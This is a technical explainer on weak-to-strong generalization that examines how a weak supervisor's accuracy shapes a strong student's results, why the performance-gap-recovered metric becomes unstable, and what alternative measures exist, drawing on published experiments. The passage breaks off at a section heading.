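# How the strength of the weak supervisor affects weak-to-strong generalization

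## Weak-to-strong training and the ways of varying the supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model learns a task from a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than that model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set up the experiment that most later work has followed. They wanted to study how people might train AI systems whose work has become too complicated for people to check. Nobody could yet study this directly, so they used a small model, the weak supervisor, in place of the human and a large model, the strong student, in place of the AI system.

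A human judge could be nearly useless on one task and nearly as good as the AI system on another. The cleanest way to study whether training works equally well in both cases is to train the same student with supervisors of different strengths.

### How the experiment works

Both models start out pretrained, meaning they have learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Neither has been trained specifically on the experiment's task, which might be to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is right or wrong.

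1. Researchers finetune the small model on correct labels for half of the examples, which means that they continue its training on this one task. The result is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor predicts labels for the other half of the examples, which it has never seen. These predictions are the weak labels, and the large model trains on them without access to a single correct label.
3. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

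The split into halves matters because models usually do better on examples they have trained on, so labels for the first half would make the supervisor look stronger than it is. Burns and colleagues also kept related examples, such as several candidate answers to one question, in the same half. They converted 22 public language datasets to two-class form with equal numbers in each class, so that guessing scores 50%. The weak labels on these tasks were soft, meaning that each was a probability, such as 0.8 for "correct", which reflected the supervisor's uncertainty as well as its prediction. They ran the same procedure on chess puzzles, where the student has to produce the best move, and on human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies.

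Naive finetuning, the simplest version, trains the student to match the weak labels with the ordinary loss function and does not correct for the supervisor's errors. Students still outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of model sizes that the OpenAI team tried. EleutherAI's interpretability team later observed the effect across 21 language datasets with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B.

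### Why a student might beat its supervisor, or only copy it

It is not obvious that a strong student should outperform its weak supervisor. The optimistic explanation is that the student already represents the task. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether a piece of code does what the user asked for. The weak labels then only have to indicate which of the many distinctions the student can already draw is the relevant one, and labels with a fair number of mistakes may be enough for that.

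Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, have direct evidence for this account. They trained 12 supervisor–student pairs on 15 tasks and looked separately at the test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The trained students answered 71.9% of these correctly. A student that merely copied its supervisor would have answered none of them. (Their training used a loss that rewards the student's confidence in its own predictions, so naive finetuning might give a lower figure.)

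The pessimistic argument is that training rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong. Given unlimited data, a student flexible enough to reproduce the supervisor's predictions should do so exactly, and would then be no more accurate than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by including the supervisor's prediction in every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. On average, the students recovered 0.2% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, compared with roughly 20% on the unmodified tasks.

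Theorists have proposed several other reasons why a student might outperform its supervisor, including heavier regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions) and stopping training before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors. Each gives the student an advantage that the supervisor lacks, but Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that none of these advantages is strictly necessary. In their analysis of linear regression, the student and supervisor have the same capacity and follow the same training rule to full convergence. The student still outperforms the supervisor, provided that the number of supervisor-labelled examples falls within an intermediate range. With too few examples the student gets too little signal, and with too many it inherits the supervisor's noise.

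Linear regression is very different from a large language model, but the result shows that the number of weak labels can determine whether the effect appears, even when the supervisor stays the same. A fair comparison of supervisors therefore gives each one the same number of examples to label.

### Gain, performance gap recovered and supervisor strength

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student that learned from it scores 75%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. The gain is student accuracy minus supervisor accuracy, here 15 percentage points. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, divides the gain by the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling:

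PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

In the example, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones. If the student does worse than its supervisor, both measures are negative.

PGR and the student's gain over its supervisor can give quite different impressions of the same experiment. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained one student, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B, under two supervisors on the science questions of the SciQ dataset. Under GPT-2, which scored 64.7%, the student reached 77.9%. Under the stronger Qwen-1.8B, which scored 83.8%, it reached 88.1%. The ceiling was 93.4% both times. PGR was nearly identical, at 0.46 and 0.45, so a reader who saw only PGR would conclude that the choice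 of supervisor hardly mattered. The gain fell from 13.2 points to 4.3, which makes the weaker supervisor look like the better teacher, although its student finished ten points lower. It is therefore safest to report the student's accuracy next to either measure, especially because PGR becomes unreliable at both ends of the range.

Neither measure accounts for how good the student was before training. In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, the untrained students averaged 75.1%, the supervisors 79.2%, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%. The gain is therefore 3.3 points, but the students improved by 7.4 points. They were less accurate than their supervisors before training, which shows that "strong" refers to what a model can do after good training, not to its initial accuracy. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors sometimes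 did worse than the same model with no finetuning. Such a student can still show a positive gain because it only has to be more accurate than a very weak supervisor.

Supervisor strength is the supervisor's accuracy on the task relative to the accuracy of guessing and the strong ceiling. A supervisor's edge over chance is its accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% on a balanced two-class task. The 60% supervisor in the example has an edge of 10 points, and the ceiling is 40 points above chance. For the SciQ student, GPT-2 is about a third of the way from chance to the ceiling, and Qwen-1.8B is more than three quarters of the way. Supervisors are near-chance if their accuracy is close to guessing, near-peers if it is close to the ceiling, and mid-strength if it is well inside that range.

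A supervisor's raw accuracy means little unless it is compared with chance and with the student's ceiling. In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran an image-recognition version of the experiment with AlexNet, an early neural network for vision, as the supervisor. AlexNet scored 56.6% on ImageNet. That would be only slightly better than chance on a yes/no task, but ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a random guess is right about 0.1% of the time. The ceiling also varies between students, so a near-peer for one student may be a mid-strength supervisor for another.

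Researchers often choose a supervisor for convenience, so some levels of supervisor strength have been studied little. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, paired Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat with the student Qwen3-4B-Base, partly because the small model did better than random on their tasks and the gap between the two models was large. This choice suited their aim of developing training methods. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat-preference task. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 within five days by filtering, reweighting and relabelling the data, among other techniques. The result shows how much a better method can improve training with one supervisor, but not how a weaker or stronger supervisor would have affected the student.

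### Three ways to make a supervisor weaker

The most common way to weaken the supervisor is to use a smaller pretrained model. Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset but spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Size mainly affects which features a model has, meaning the patterns in the input that it can detect and use to make decisions. If a small model has no feature for some distinction, it will not easily learn one from more labelled examples of the task, and it will tend to make errors wherever that distinction matters.

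Size also changes which examples a model gets wrong, not only how many. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, compared a very small and a large version of the language model BERT on three datasets. The large version was more accurate overall by 2 to 10 percentage points, but it was worse than the small one on at least 1–4% of the examples, even after they allowed for random variation between training runs. So a larger supervisor's errors are not just a subset of a smaller one's.

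Another way to vary the supervisor is to keep the same model and change how long it is trained. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) retrained only AlexNet's classification head, the final layer that turns features into a category, for different numbers of iterations. They used each version to supervise the same student, a vision model with a ceiling of 74%. AlexNet's features stayed the same, so the weaker supervisors were weaker because their last layer had not yet fitted the task well.

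These two methods overlap more than they seem to. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, examined checkpoints of language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They found that models of different sizes, compared at equal perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), were improving most on similar words. An early checkpoint of a large model may therefore behave much like a fully trained small one. However, that evidence concerns pretraining. Cutting finetuning short, as Liu and Alahi did, leaves a model with all its pretrained features but a poorly fitted decision rule, a combination that a small model cannot reproduce. Studies that vary "training steps" should therefore specify whether they cut pretraining or finetuning short.

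The last method needs no supervising model, because researchers take the correct labels and flip some of them at random. Flipping 30% of the labels on a two-class task gives a "supervisor" of exactly 70% accuracy, and any other strength is as easy to produce. Changing the strength changes only the amount of noise. Nothing in the input indicates which labels are wrong, so the student has no pattern of errors to learn. This method gives the tightest control over strength but the least realistic supervisor, since people and models don't make mistakes at random. Flipped labels are also just yes or no, whereas a model can supply probabilities, and a student may learn more from those at the same accuracy. A fair comparison between flipped labels and a real supervisor's labels therefore uses the same format for both.

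### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal supervision

Supervisors with the same accuracy can teach a student different errors. For example, a small model that misreads most questions containing a negation, a larger model whose training was stopped early, and a set of correct labels with 30% flipped could all score 70%. A student could learn to mishandle negation from the small model, but it could not learn a comparable error from the flipped labels.

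Burns and colleagues ran a controlled version of this comparison in 2023. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized GPT-4-family model computes for SciQ questions. The supervisors could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor's predictions. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000. The students improved very little on these supervisors. The team then replaced the weak labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched that of the weak labels. Students trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels, although supervisor strength was the same in both conditions.

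Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why supervisors with the same average error can produce students with different errors, for students whose predictions are linear in the training labels. Such a student reproduces the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The settings differ only in whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error. The experiments are synthetic and leave open how often real supervisors differ this much.

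Experiments with real language models support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Goel and colleagues measured how much each supervisor's mistakes overlapped with those of the untrained student, beyond the overlap expected by chance given their accuracies. Students improved more from training when the overlap was smaller, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation reflects the accuracy gap between the two models, and controlling for the gap weakened it to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. Accuracy probably accounts for most of a supervisor's usefulness in ordinary experiments, but not all of it, and a curve of student accuracy against supervisor accuracy can change shape with the method used to weaken the supervisor.

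That complicates each of the main questions about supervisor strength. Does the gain vanish as the supervisor approaches chance accuracy, or can a small edge over chance suffice with enough labels? Do a supervisor's errors change in kind as it improves, or only become rarer? Mid-strength supervisors might be the worst case, if their mistakes are regular enough for a student to learn and still common enough to hurt the student's performance. Is PGR, the score most experiments report, still informative when the supervisor is close to chance or close to the ceiling?

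## Why performance gap recovered is unreliable for very weak and nearly equal supervisors

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated by dividing by the accuracy gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling. When the supervisor is nearly as strong as the student, this gap is small, so small errors in the measured accuracies become large errors in PGR. When the supervisor's accuracy is close to chance, the gap is large and measurement errors affect PGR less, but a student can get a high PGR without learning anything from the weak labels.

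PGR is still widely used. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) calls it "a commonly adopted criterion". *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) applies the same ratio to models that write out their reasoning and uses a student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling.

### How measurement error grows as the gap shrinks

Write s, w and c for the measured accuracies of the student, the supervisor and the ceiling, so that P = (s − w)/(c − w). An error in any of the three shifts P by a different amount:

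- If s comes out one point too high, P rises by 1/(c − w).
- If w comes out one point too high, P changes by −(1 − P)/(c − w), because the gain and the gap both shrink.
- If c comes out one point too high, P changes by −P/(c − w).

When the three errors are independent, their squared effects add up. The standard error of P, meaning the typical size of its error, is then approximately

SE(P) ≈ √[σs² + (1 − P)²σw² + P²σc²] / (c − w)

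where σs, σw and σc are the standard errors of the three accuracies. An accuracy of 85% measured on 1,000 test items has a standard error of about 1.13 percentage points. With P = 0.5, the square root comes to 1.38 points. Divided by a 30-point gap, that gives a standard error of about 0.05. Divided by a 2-point gap, it gives about 0.7. (Accuracies 30 points apart can't all be near 85%, but 65%, 80% and 95% lead to almost the same answer.)

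A measured PGR of 0.5 across a 2-point gap could therefore come from a student that did worse than its supervisor or from one that beat the ceiling. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items, so matching the precision of the 30-point case would take 225,000 items instead of 1,000. The formula is also an approximation that fails when the gap is this small. The measured gap has a standard error of 1.6 points, so in about one test in ten the ceiling would score no higher than the supervisor, even though it is really 2 points higher.

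These figures somewhat overstate the error, since researchers usually test all three models on the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers all three accuracies together, and the shared shift cancels out of both the gain and the gap. Only questions that some models get right and others get wrong contribute to the error in P. If such questions make up 10% of the 1,000, and each model is the odd one out equally often, the standard error of P for the 2-point gap falls from 0.69 to 0.35. If they make up 30%, it falls only to 0.61.

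Using a shared test set does not reduce variation between training runs. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained each student three times with different random seeds. On SciQ, the supervisor Pythia-1.4B was 21.3 points below the ceiling, and its students had an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. On slot filling, where a model extracts details such as a restaurant's name from a request, the supervisor OPT-1.3B was only 8.3 points below the ceiling. Its students' scores also varied more, at 0.660 ± 0.059. Their PGR was −0.066 ± 0.715, a range too wide to show whether they did better or worse than their supervisor.

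Even these ranges are probably too narrow. Both match the student's variation divided by the gap, which suggests that Cui and colleagues treated the supervisor's and ceiling's accuracies as exact. The ranges also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. SciQ has 1,000 test questions, so this uncertainty adds a standard error of about 1.3 points to the student's accuracy, more than the 0.9 points of variation between runs.

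### When the ceiling is no higher than the supervisor

If the ceiling equals the supervisor's accuracy, PGR is undefined. If the ceiling is lower, the sign flips, so students that beat the supervisor get negative scores and students that do worse get positive ones. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) reports such a case, with Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B. On HellaSwag, a set of commonsense multiple-choice questions, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling was 89.1%. The naively finetuned student scored 86.6%, worse than both, yet its PGR would be about +9. Another student, trained only on the labels that the supervisor gave most consistently, scored 90.0%, better than both, yet its PGR would be −2. The paper rightly leaves these entries blank and calls the measure invalid in such cases, but this means PGR can't be used to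 compare students where the supervisor is closest to them in strength.

A small positive gap can be more misleading, because the resulting PGR looks usable. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the same supervisor scored 11.6%, the ceiling was 12.6% and the student scored 9.2%, for a PGR of −2.43. With the weaker Llama2-7B as supervisor, Llama3-8B had almost the same PGR, −2.44, on a test of everyday moral judgement. But there the student scored 18.5 points below its supervisor, compared with 2.4 points on GSM8K.

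The "ceiling" can also be exceeded, because it is the result of one way of training on correct labels and another way may do better. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which studies models that learn people's preferences between chatbot replies, one method's students finished 0.11 points above the ceiling on average. So a PGR slightly above 1 is not necessarily a mistake, although it may well be noise when the supervisor and student are nearly equal.

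PGRs are comparable only if their ceiling models were trained in comparable ways. When Burns and colleagues tested an extra round of finetuning on chatbot conversations, they gave it to the ceiling model as well as the student, because it also improved models trained on correct labels. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

### Why very weak supervisors need an untrained-student baseline

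Suppose a supervisor scores 50% by guessing, the ceiling is 90%, and the student can already score 75% without training on the weak labels. If training on them doesn't change its accuracy, its PGR is 25/40, or 0.63, even though the supervisor contributed nothing. That PGR would count as a good result in most papers.

Suppose a student has 75% accuracy before training, training doesn't change it, and the strong ceiling is 90%. Its PGR would be 0.50 under a 60% supervisor, 0.25 under a 70% supervisor and −0.50 under an 80% supervisor. A study could therefore find that PGR falls steadily as supervisors improve, even if no student in it learned anything. The student's gain over its supervisor has the same problem, since it would fall from 15 points to −5.

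Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring the untrained student's accuracy, u, and reporting how much training added, s − u. If they want a ratio, they can use (s − u)/(c − u), the share of the possible improvement that training on the weak labels achieved. Because the student is the same throughout, the denominator is the same for every supervisor, so the ratio ranks supervisors exactly as student accuracy does. The ratio also remains stable when the supervisor is nearly as strong as the student. It is unstable only if training on correct labels barely improves the student, and a task where that happens is a poor choice for studying supervision.

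A fair baseline is somewhat hard to set because a model's accuracy before finetuning depends on the prompt. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, with either no examples or five correctly labelled ones. For the largest models, however, prompts with five examples performed nearly as well as finetuning on many of the tasks, so the baseline matters most for the strongest students.

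In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024), a positive PGR hid a large shortfall in the student's performance. The student was Llama2-70B, and the supervisor was Gemma-2B, which scored 25.2% on GSM8K. After naive finetuning on Gemma's solutions to 7,000 problems, the student scored 29.0%, a PGR of 0.08. Without finetuning, the same student scored 56.5% when its prompt contained four of Gemma's solutions, and 64.1% with a more carefully chosen set of examples. These prompts used weak labels, so they aren't a pure untrained baseline, but they show that naive finetuning left the student far below what it could already do.

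It is also hard to tell whether a supervisor that scores near chance is better than guessing. With 1,000 test items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. If a supervisor scores 51% and nothing else is known about it, there is about a one-in-four chance that its true accuracy is below 50%. In that case, its labels would be wrong slightly more often than right, and a student that learned from them faithfully would get worse.

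PGR hardly changes when the supervisor's accuracy moves from just above 50% to just below it. If the student is at 70% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 0.49 for a supervisor at 51% and 0.51 for one at 49%. Distinguishing an accuracy of 51% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 10,000 test items. Researchers who have the correct answers can also check the weak labels directly to find exactly how many of the student's training labels were right.

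### How PGR can rank supervisors in the wrong order

Suppose the ceiling accuracy is 90%. A supervisor with 60% accuracy produces a student with 80%, so the PGR is 20/30, or 0.67. A supervisor with 80% accuracy produces a student with 84%, so the PGR is 4/10, or 0.4. Choosing the supervisor with the higher PGR would give the less accurate student.

Rearranging the definition shows why:

c − s = (1 − P)(c − w)

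The left side is how far the student remains below the ceiling, which depends on both the PGR and the size of the initial gap. The 60% supervisor's student closed two thirds of a 30-point gap and is still 10 points below the ceiling. The 80% supervisor's student closed less than half of a 10-point gap and is 6 points below. A student of the 80% supervisor could have a PGR of 0 and still be as accurate as the 60% supervisor's student.

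In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K results, the stronger supervisor produced a more accurate student but a lower PGR. Their method trains the student only on problems where its own answer agrees with the supervisor's. Under Llama2-7B, which scored 33.8%, their best student reached 63.8%, with a PGR of 0.79. Under Mistral-7B, which scored 59.5%, the best student reached 68.4%, with a PGR of 0.71. The difference in student accuracy was larger with naive finetuning, where PGRs of 0.22 under Llama2-7B and 0.15 under Mistral-7B imply accuracies of about 42% and 61%. Yang and colleagues concluded that differences in PGR between supervisors "do not provide meaningful insights" and used accuracy in their main results.

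PGR still ranks training methods in the same order as accuracy does when they share a supervisor, a student and a ceiling, because it is then student accuracy on a different scale. But the size of an improvement in PGR can mislead. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, Guo and Yang's filtering of inconsistent labels raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points with Llama2-7B as supervisor and by 1.5 points with Mistral-7B. The 2.8-point gain raised PGR by 0.14, and the 1.5-point gain raised it by 0.48.

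### How studies summarize unstable values

Burns and colleagues plotted the median PGR across their 22 language tasks. A median has the advantage that one task with a tiny gap can't dominate the result, as it can with a mean. The disadvantage is that it also conceals large failures. Guo and Yang's results for Llama2-7B supervising Llama3-8B, with naive finetuning, show how much the choice of summary matters:

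| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 80.1% | 78.6% | 89.1% | −0.17 |
| MMLU | 40.4% | 44.8% | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| Moral judgement | 79.0% | 60.5% | 86.5% | −2.44 |
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 7.1% | 12.6% | 0.19 |

The mean PGR is −0.55, which suggests that weak supervision did serious harm, but the median is 0.01, which suggests that it made no difference. A third option is to divide the average gain by the average gap, which gives −0.33 here. This ratio of averages is more stable than the mean PGR because tasks with small gaps get little weight, and unlike the median, it reflects the 18.5 points lost on moral judgement. But it mostly describes the tasks with large gaps, so researchers would need to calculate it separately for near-peer supervisors to learn much about them.

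EleutherAI dealt with small gaps by dropping the four of its 25 datasets on which the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999 ROC AUC. ROC AUC measures how reliably a model ranks a positive example above a negative one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Dropping these datasets was reasonable, because PGR would have been meaningless with gaps of less than 0.001. The finding that students beat their supervisors on all of the other 21 therefore applies to tasks where the models had room to improve. EleutherAI's PGRs are also hard to compare with those based on accuracy, because AUC does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no.

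One of EleutherAI's plots cuts off some extremely low PGRs, as the text acknowledges. Cropping keeps the typical results readable, but readers can't tell how low the missing values were. Listing each missing PGR with the performance gap in its denominator would show whether the training failed or the gap was tiny.

When several supervisors train one student, there is no single supervisor accuracy to put in the PGR formula. Cui and colleagues calculated PGR against each supervisor and averaged the results, so the score depends on which supervisors are in the group. On SciQ, a student trained on labels from TinyLlama alone, the strongest of their five supervisors, and a student trained on the combined labels of all five both scored 0.832. The first student's PGR was 0.603, and the second's was 0.643 because its average included the four weaker supervisors.

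### Alternatives to PGR

For a fixed student, final accuracy is the safest basis for ranking supervisors. In the 1,000-item example, its standard error is about 1.1 points whether the gap is 30 points or 2. Final accuracy alone doesn't show whether the student outperformed its supervisor, since a student at 84% has beaten an 80% supervisor but not an 88% one. A paper that reports the accuracies of the untrained student, the supervisor, the trained student and the ceiling lets readers calculate any of the other measures.

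The gain shows whether the student outperformed its supervisor, and its error also doesn't grow sharply as the gap shrinks. In the same example, the error is about 1.6 points at any gap if the errors are independent. However, a supervisor 2 points below the ceiling leaves room for a gain of only about 2 points, so gains tend to fall as supervisors get stronger, as they did in Lang and colleagues' SciQ experiment.

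The shortfall can be more informative than PGR because it can be divided into the points lost to each cause. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* uses it for students trained on preferences from one dataset and tested on another. Naively finetuned students scored 6.37 points below a model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. The change of dataset accounted for 5.22 of those points, since a student trained on correct labels from the first dataset lost that much too. The other 1.15 points came from using weak labels. A single PGR for the whole comparison would have combined the two causes.

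Researchers who keep PGR can set a minimum gap. With 1,000 items, accuracies near 85% and P = 0.5, a standard error below 0.1 requires a gap of about 14 points. That rules out most near-peer supervisors, so PGR becomes more reliable mainly because it covers fewer cases. Selecting pairs this way can also introduce a bias. Chance will have exaggerated the gap in some of the selected pairs, by making the ceiling look too high or the supervisor look too weak. Overestimating the ceiling lowers PGR, while underestimating the supervisor usually raises it. If the two errors are about equally large, together they pull PGR towards 0.5. Choosing the pairs on one set of questions and calculating PGR on another avoids this bias.

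Confidence intervals designed for ratios show when the data are insufficient to estimate PGR. For each possible PGR value P, Fieller's method tests whether measurement error could explain the difference between s − w and P(c − w), and the interval contains every value that passes. For the 30-point gap above, the 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.59. For the 2-point gap, every value passes, however large or negative, so the test provides no information about PGR. In this example, the interval stops being finite once the measured gap is below about 3 points. Researchers can also use the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the test questions and recalculating all three accuracies. This accounts for the shared test set, but not for variation between training runs.

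Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, propose a measure with a more practical purpose. Somebody had to provide correct labels to train the supervisor, and those labels could have trained the student directly. Their outperforming ratio compares the two options:

outperforming ratio = error of the strong model trained on the small labelled set / error of the student trained on weak labels

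Error here means the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true values. A ratio above 1 means that using a weak supervisor was worthwhile. If the ratio is below 1, training the strong model on the correct labels would have worked better and taken fewer resources. The denominator is the student's error, so the ratio becomes unstable when the student is almost perfect, but not merely because the supervisor is close to the ceiling.

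The outperforming ratio can disagree with PGR, because a student may do better than its supervisor but worse than direct training. Dong and colleagues observed this in a synthetic regression task where the supervisor and the student relied on largely the same features. They also found that both measures can fall as the labelled set grows. Additional correct labels strengthen the supervisor and, in their analysis, also reduce the random part of the student's error. But they improve the models the student is compared with too, so a falling ratio doesn't mean that the student got worse. If the supervisors differ only in size and all train on the same labelled set, the ratio's numerator stays fixed, and the ratio ranks them by their students' error.

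## How the student's accuracy changes as the supervisor gets stronger

A more accurate supervisor usually makes the same student more accurate, but the size of the gain varies widely between tasks. On some tasks, the student gains almost as many points of accuracy as the supervisor does, while on others, a supervisor that is right four times as often barely changes the student's accuracy.

PGR gives a simple way to describe this variation. With s, w and c for the accuracies of the student, the supervisor and the ceiling, and P for PGR, the definition rearranges to

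s = (1 − P)w + Pc

If PGR stays constant at P while the supervisor improves, each extra point of supervisor accuracy adds 1 − P points to the student's accuracy. That is 0.9 points at a PGR of 0.1 and 0.1 points at a PGR of 0.9. The student improves faster than this if PGR rises with supervisor strength, and improves more slowly or gets worse if PGR falls.

### Recent experiments with open models

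Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on maths problems with labels from three supervisors. Two were smaller models from the same family, and the third was Qwen3-8B itself before this training. The students learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem several times and earns a reward for solutions that agree with the label. The main purpose of the work was to filter out unreliable labels, but the team also trained students on unfiltered ones. These students had the following scores on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition:

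| Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Accuracy with correct labels | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 21.7 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 27.2% | 28.7% | 16.3 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 28.4% | 7.9 | 0.83 |

Supervisor accuracy more than quadrupled from the first row of the table to the last, but the students' final accuracies were all within 1.2 points of one another. The students' gain over their supervisors fell by nearly two thirds only because the supervisors got better. The student scored 18.9% before training, and training on any of the supervisors' labels produced 83–85% of the improvement that training on correct labels did.

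Reinforcement learning may explain why the supervisor's strength mattered so little. If a label is wrong and none of the student's attempts produce the same wrong answer, every attempt gets the same reward and the student learns nothing from that problem. Many wrong labels would then reduce the number of useful examples without teaching the student errors. The AIME scores also don't show how accurate the labels were, because the supervisors labelled problems from Omni-MATH, a different collection.

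Supervisor strength mattered more in Cui and colleagues' experiments, which used ordinary finetuning. Five small models each supervised Qwen-7B on SciQ science questions, where the ceiling was 89.8%:

| Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.5% | 77.5% | 0.42 |
| OPT-1.3B | 69.9% | 80.7% | 0.54 |
| GPT2-Large | 71.7% | 80.8% | 0.50 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 72.9% | 82.3% | 0.56 |
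| TinyLlama | 73.1% | 83.2% | 0.60 |

In a straight-line fit to these results, student accuracy rises by about one point per point of supervisor accuracy. A constant PGR of 0.5 would give only half a point, so the rise in PGR accounts for the rest. However, the supervisors span less than five points of accuracy, and they come from different model families, so they may also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make.

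The same five models showed no such pattern when they supervised Llama-2-7B on slot filling. The weakest supervisor scored 65.1 and its student 69.0. TinyLlama, the second strongest, scored 67.6 and its student only 66.7. The supervisors' scores were within three points of one another, and one student's score varied by about six points between training runs, so this experiment could easily have missed a real trend.

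The effect is clearer when the supervisors differ more in strength. In Lang and colleagues' SciQ experiment, a supervisor that was 19 points more accurate produced a student that was 10 points more accurate, about what the formula gives for their constant PGR of 0.45. In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, the accuracy of naively finetuned students rose from 29% under the weakest supervisor to about 61% under the strongest.

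*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which trains models to give answers that people prefer, also found that supervisors closer in size to the student helped more. A 7-billion-parameter student improved considerably more under a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than under a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The training method contrasts preferred with less preferred answers, so the result may not apply to naive finetuning.

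### A weak supervisor alongside correct data

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, the largest recent comparison of supervisors, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, once with each of 24 supervisors. The supervisors differed in size and in how much text they had trained on. The student learned to predict the real next token and, at the same time, to match the supervisor's probabilities for it.

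Without a supervisor, the student had a perplexity of 12.2 on held-out text (lower is better). Supervisors with a perplexity of 14.4 or above made the student worse, by up to 2.9%. Those at 14.0 or below improved it, even though several of them were worse than the unsupervised student. This pattern held across supervisor sizes. A small model trained on 50 billion tokens and a model five times larger trained on 10 billion had similar perplexities, and they harmed the student by similar amounts (0.3% and 0.4%).

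These students also learned from the real text, so the experiment tests whether adding a weak supervisor helps more than training on correct data alone. In naive finetuning, the student has no correct data to offset the supervisor's errors. Lu and Liu tried several weights on each supervisor's predictions and kept the best. With the weakest supervisors, students did best at the lowest weight tried, 0.2, so an even lower weight might have done less harm.

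### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

In 2023, Burns and colleagues compared supervisors over a much wider range of strength, using models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The results differed sharply among three kinds of task.

On the 22 language tasks, the median PGR was above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than its supervisor. PGR rose with supervisor size and was often above 50% for the largest students. When supervisor accuracy and PGR both rise, student accuracy must rise too, because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is smaller and the student closes a larger share of it.

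On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Students were about as accurate as these supervisors, and making the student larger hardly helped. With supervisors only slightly smaller than the student, PGR could exceed 40%. The student's gain over its supervisor is PGR multiplied by the supervisor's gap to the ceiling, so it was near zero for the smallest supervisors and had to shrink as that gap closed. The largest gains on chess therefore came from supervisors of intermediate size.

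The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. At a constant PGR of 10%, a student gains 0.9 points of accuracy for each point its supervisor gains. The student is only a little better than its supervisor, so the most direct way to improve it is to improve the supervisor.

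With the supervisor fixed, PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell on chess. The chess result led the team to try supervising through a chain of intermediate models.

Burns and colleagues ordered their supervisors by compute, which is only a rough guide to supervisor strength. Ten times more compute might add 15 points of accuracy on one task and almost nothing on another. A curve of PGR against supervisor size can therefore have a different shape from a curve of PGR against supervisor accuracy, especially when it shows the median over many tasks.

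### One supervisor with different amounts of training

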